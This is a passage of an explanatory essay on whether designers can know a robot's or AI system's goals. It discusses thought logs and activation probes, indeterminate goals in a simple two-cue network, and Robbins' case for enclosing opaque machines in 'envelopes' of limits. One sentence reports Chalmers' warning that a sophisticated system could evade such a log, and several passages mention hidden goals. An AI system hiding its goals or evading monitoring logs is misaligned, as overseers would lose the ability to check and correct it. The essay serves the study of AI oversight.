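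Finally, researchers would need better tools. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers located the part of a language model that was important for saying the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited that part so the model would say Rome. The model began to recommend flying to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it's hard to say what a log should record about its belief.

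Another team combined three probes of a model's activations. One detected people's names, one detected countries, and the third matched names to countries. Together they produced whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This worked in a small invented world where the researchers knew all the facts. Probes for goals are harder to build because researchers would first need some other way to know which goals the system has.

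Chalmers wrote this in January 2025. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic presented in 2026 come closer to a thought log, because they produce sentences without anyone having to list the possible propositions first, but those sentences contain too many false claims for a designer to treat each one as a log entry. Chalmers expects the project to take decades and warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the log.

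### When there is no definite goal to find

Even a perfect log might not show which of two goals a robot has, because the robot may not definitely have either. This is different from having a hidden goal. The two-cue network with weights of (0.9, 0.1), for example, already relied on colour before any test revealed it.

The robot with weights of (0.5, 0.5) relies equally on both cues. If only one cue were right and the robot had to choose whether to reach, a little camera noise could determine what it did. There is no answer to whether it is "really" after the colour or the position. The designer isn't missing anything, because she can read both weights and there is nothing else to find.

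More testing can uncover a hidden goal, but it won't give this network a preference, whereas more training can. With a step size of 0.1, one training example with only the right colour and a target of 1 would change the weights to (0.55, 0.5), making colour count slightly more. A test could therefore create the preference it was supposed to reveal if the robot learns during use and gets a reward for its choice.

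These conditions would be hard to tell apart in a large network. If the robot has a hidden goal, different tests should mostly point to the same one, whether the designer moves the objects or edits the activations. If it has no definite goal, the results may depend on trivial details. But the results may also vary because the tests are bad or the goal is complicated, as with the agent that collected keys and sometimes opened chests.

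Chalmers discusses language models whose answers to a question change with its wording. He suggests treating them like people in a state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", who lack a definite belief but may have something like one in certain contexts. A robot could likewise have in-between goals. It might be disposed to follow the basket on a tidy table and to go to the usual spot on a cluttered one, and a good log would record both dispositions.

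Children can be in this condition too. A child who insists on her red cup may never have settled whether she cares that it's red or that it's hers, because no one has offered her a blue cup of her own. Her parents rarely worry about this, since either would be a normal thing for a child to want. A designer can't be as relaxed about a robot, because its training may also fit goals that no person would have.

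### Enclosing the robot instead of reading it

Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that people can often use a machine responsibly without knowing how it reaches its decisions. In robotics, an "envelope" is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the idea more broadly to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because engineers built a closed box around a simple mechanism, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would have to deal with everything in the kitchen.

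Robbins thinks envelopes also determine when an opaque machine is acceptable. We need to know its training data, the boundaries within which it works, its possible inputs, its function and its possible outputs, and then restrict its use accordingly. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is harmless even if we can't understand its reasoning, because it can only make legal moves. A robot with spinning blades may be acceptable in a protected arena. Parents do something similar when they lock up the bleach, which keeps their toddler safe even if they don't know why the toddler wants it.

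A warehouse arm and a general household robot show how much this depends on the machine:

| What we need to know | Warehouse arm | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recordings of similar arms and stock | Many kinds of robot, plus text and pictures from the web |
| Boundaries | A fenced area | Almost any home |
| Inputs | Known bins and items | Whatever people own, do or ask for |
| Function | Move the requested item to a box | Help with chores |
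| Outputs | Movements behind a fence | Movements near people, stoves and medicines |

For the warehouse arm, this is almost enough. The arm may have learned to go to a certain spot instead of to the box, but the result will usually be a tin on the floor, and the company can count how often this happens. The company also has to consider the worst the arm could do, such as throwing a heavy item over the fence. A speed limit that the network can't change would prevent this, whatever goal the network has. If the arm keeps learning, the company needs to check its performance more often, but the fence still protects people.

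The household robot is much harder to enclose. The company may have a complete list of the training data and still not know how the robot will handle an object that isn't on it. "Help with chores" is also too vague to define success. Robbins points out that "wash dishes" may or may not include collecting them from around the house or sweeping up broken glass. He imagines a robot that scrubs a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistakes a tablet computer for a plate.

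Robbins acknowledges that his requirements would exclude general-purpose AI, but in 2019 he thought this was no great loss because such machines weren't on the horizon. He pointed out that robots had only recently learned to open a door. By 2025 the robot that Black and colleagues trained was cleaning kitchens it had never seen. It's far from able to do everything a person can, but it is already too general for an envelope as tight as a dishwasher's. By Robbins's standard, using a machine that could do serious harm is wrong if a suitable envelope is too difficult to build, and he reaches this conclusion about driverless cars on ordinary roads.

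A standard that rejects every household robot seems too strict, because even partial limits on a robot's behavior can prevent a lot of harm. Engineers could limit the robot's force and speed, keep it away from the stove and allow only certain chores. These limits would make it much less dangerous to bump into, but they wouldn't stop it from gently putting a bottle of pills where a child can reach it. To rule that out, the company would have to keep the robot away from medicines or have good evidence about how it decides where to put things.

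A tighter envelope also places more demands on the people inside it. Floridi worries that people will have to adapt to a world arranged for machines, and Robbins accepts that some envelopes may be unethical for this reason. In a home, people might have to leave the furniture where it is, or always keep the laundry basket in the same place so the robot can find it.

Parents loosen restrictions as a child grows. They take down the stair gate once she has climbed the stairs safely many times and seems to understand that falling hurts. A company could collect a similar record of safe behavior for its robot, but it would have less reason to assume the robot understood the danger. Each time it removed a restriction, the company would need evidence of how the robot behaves in the situations the restriction had prevented.
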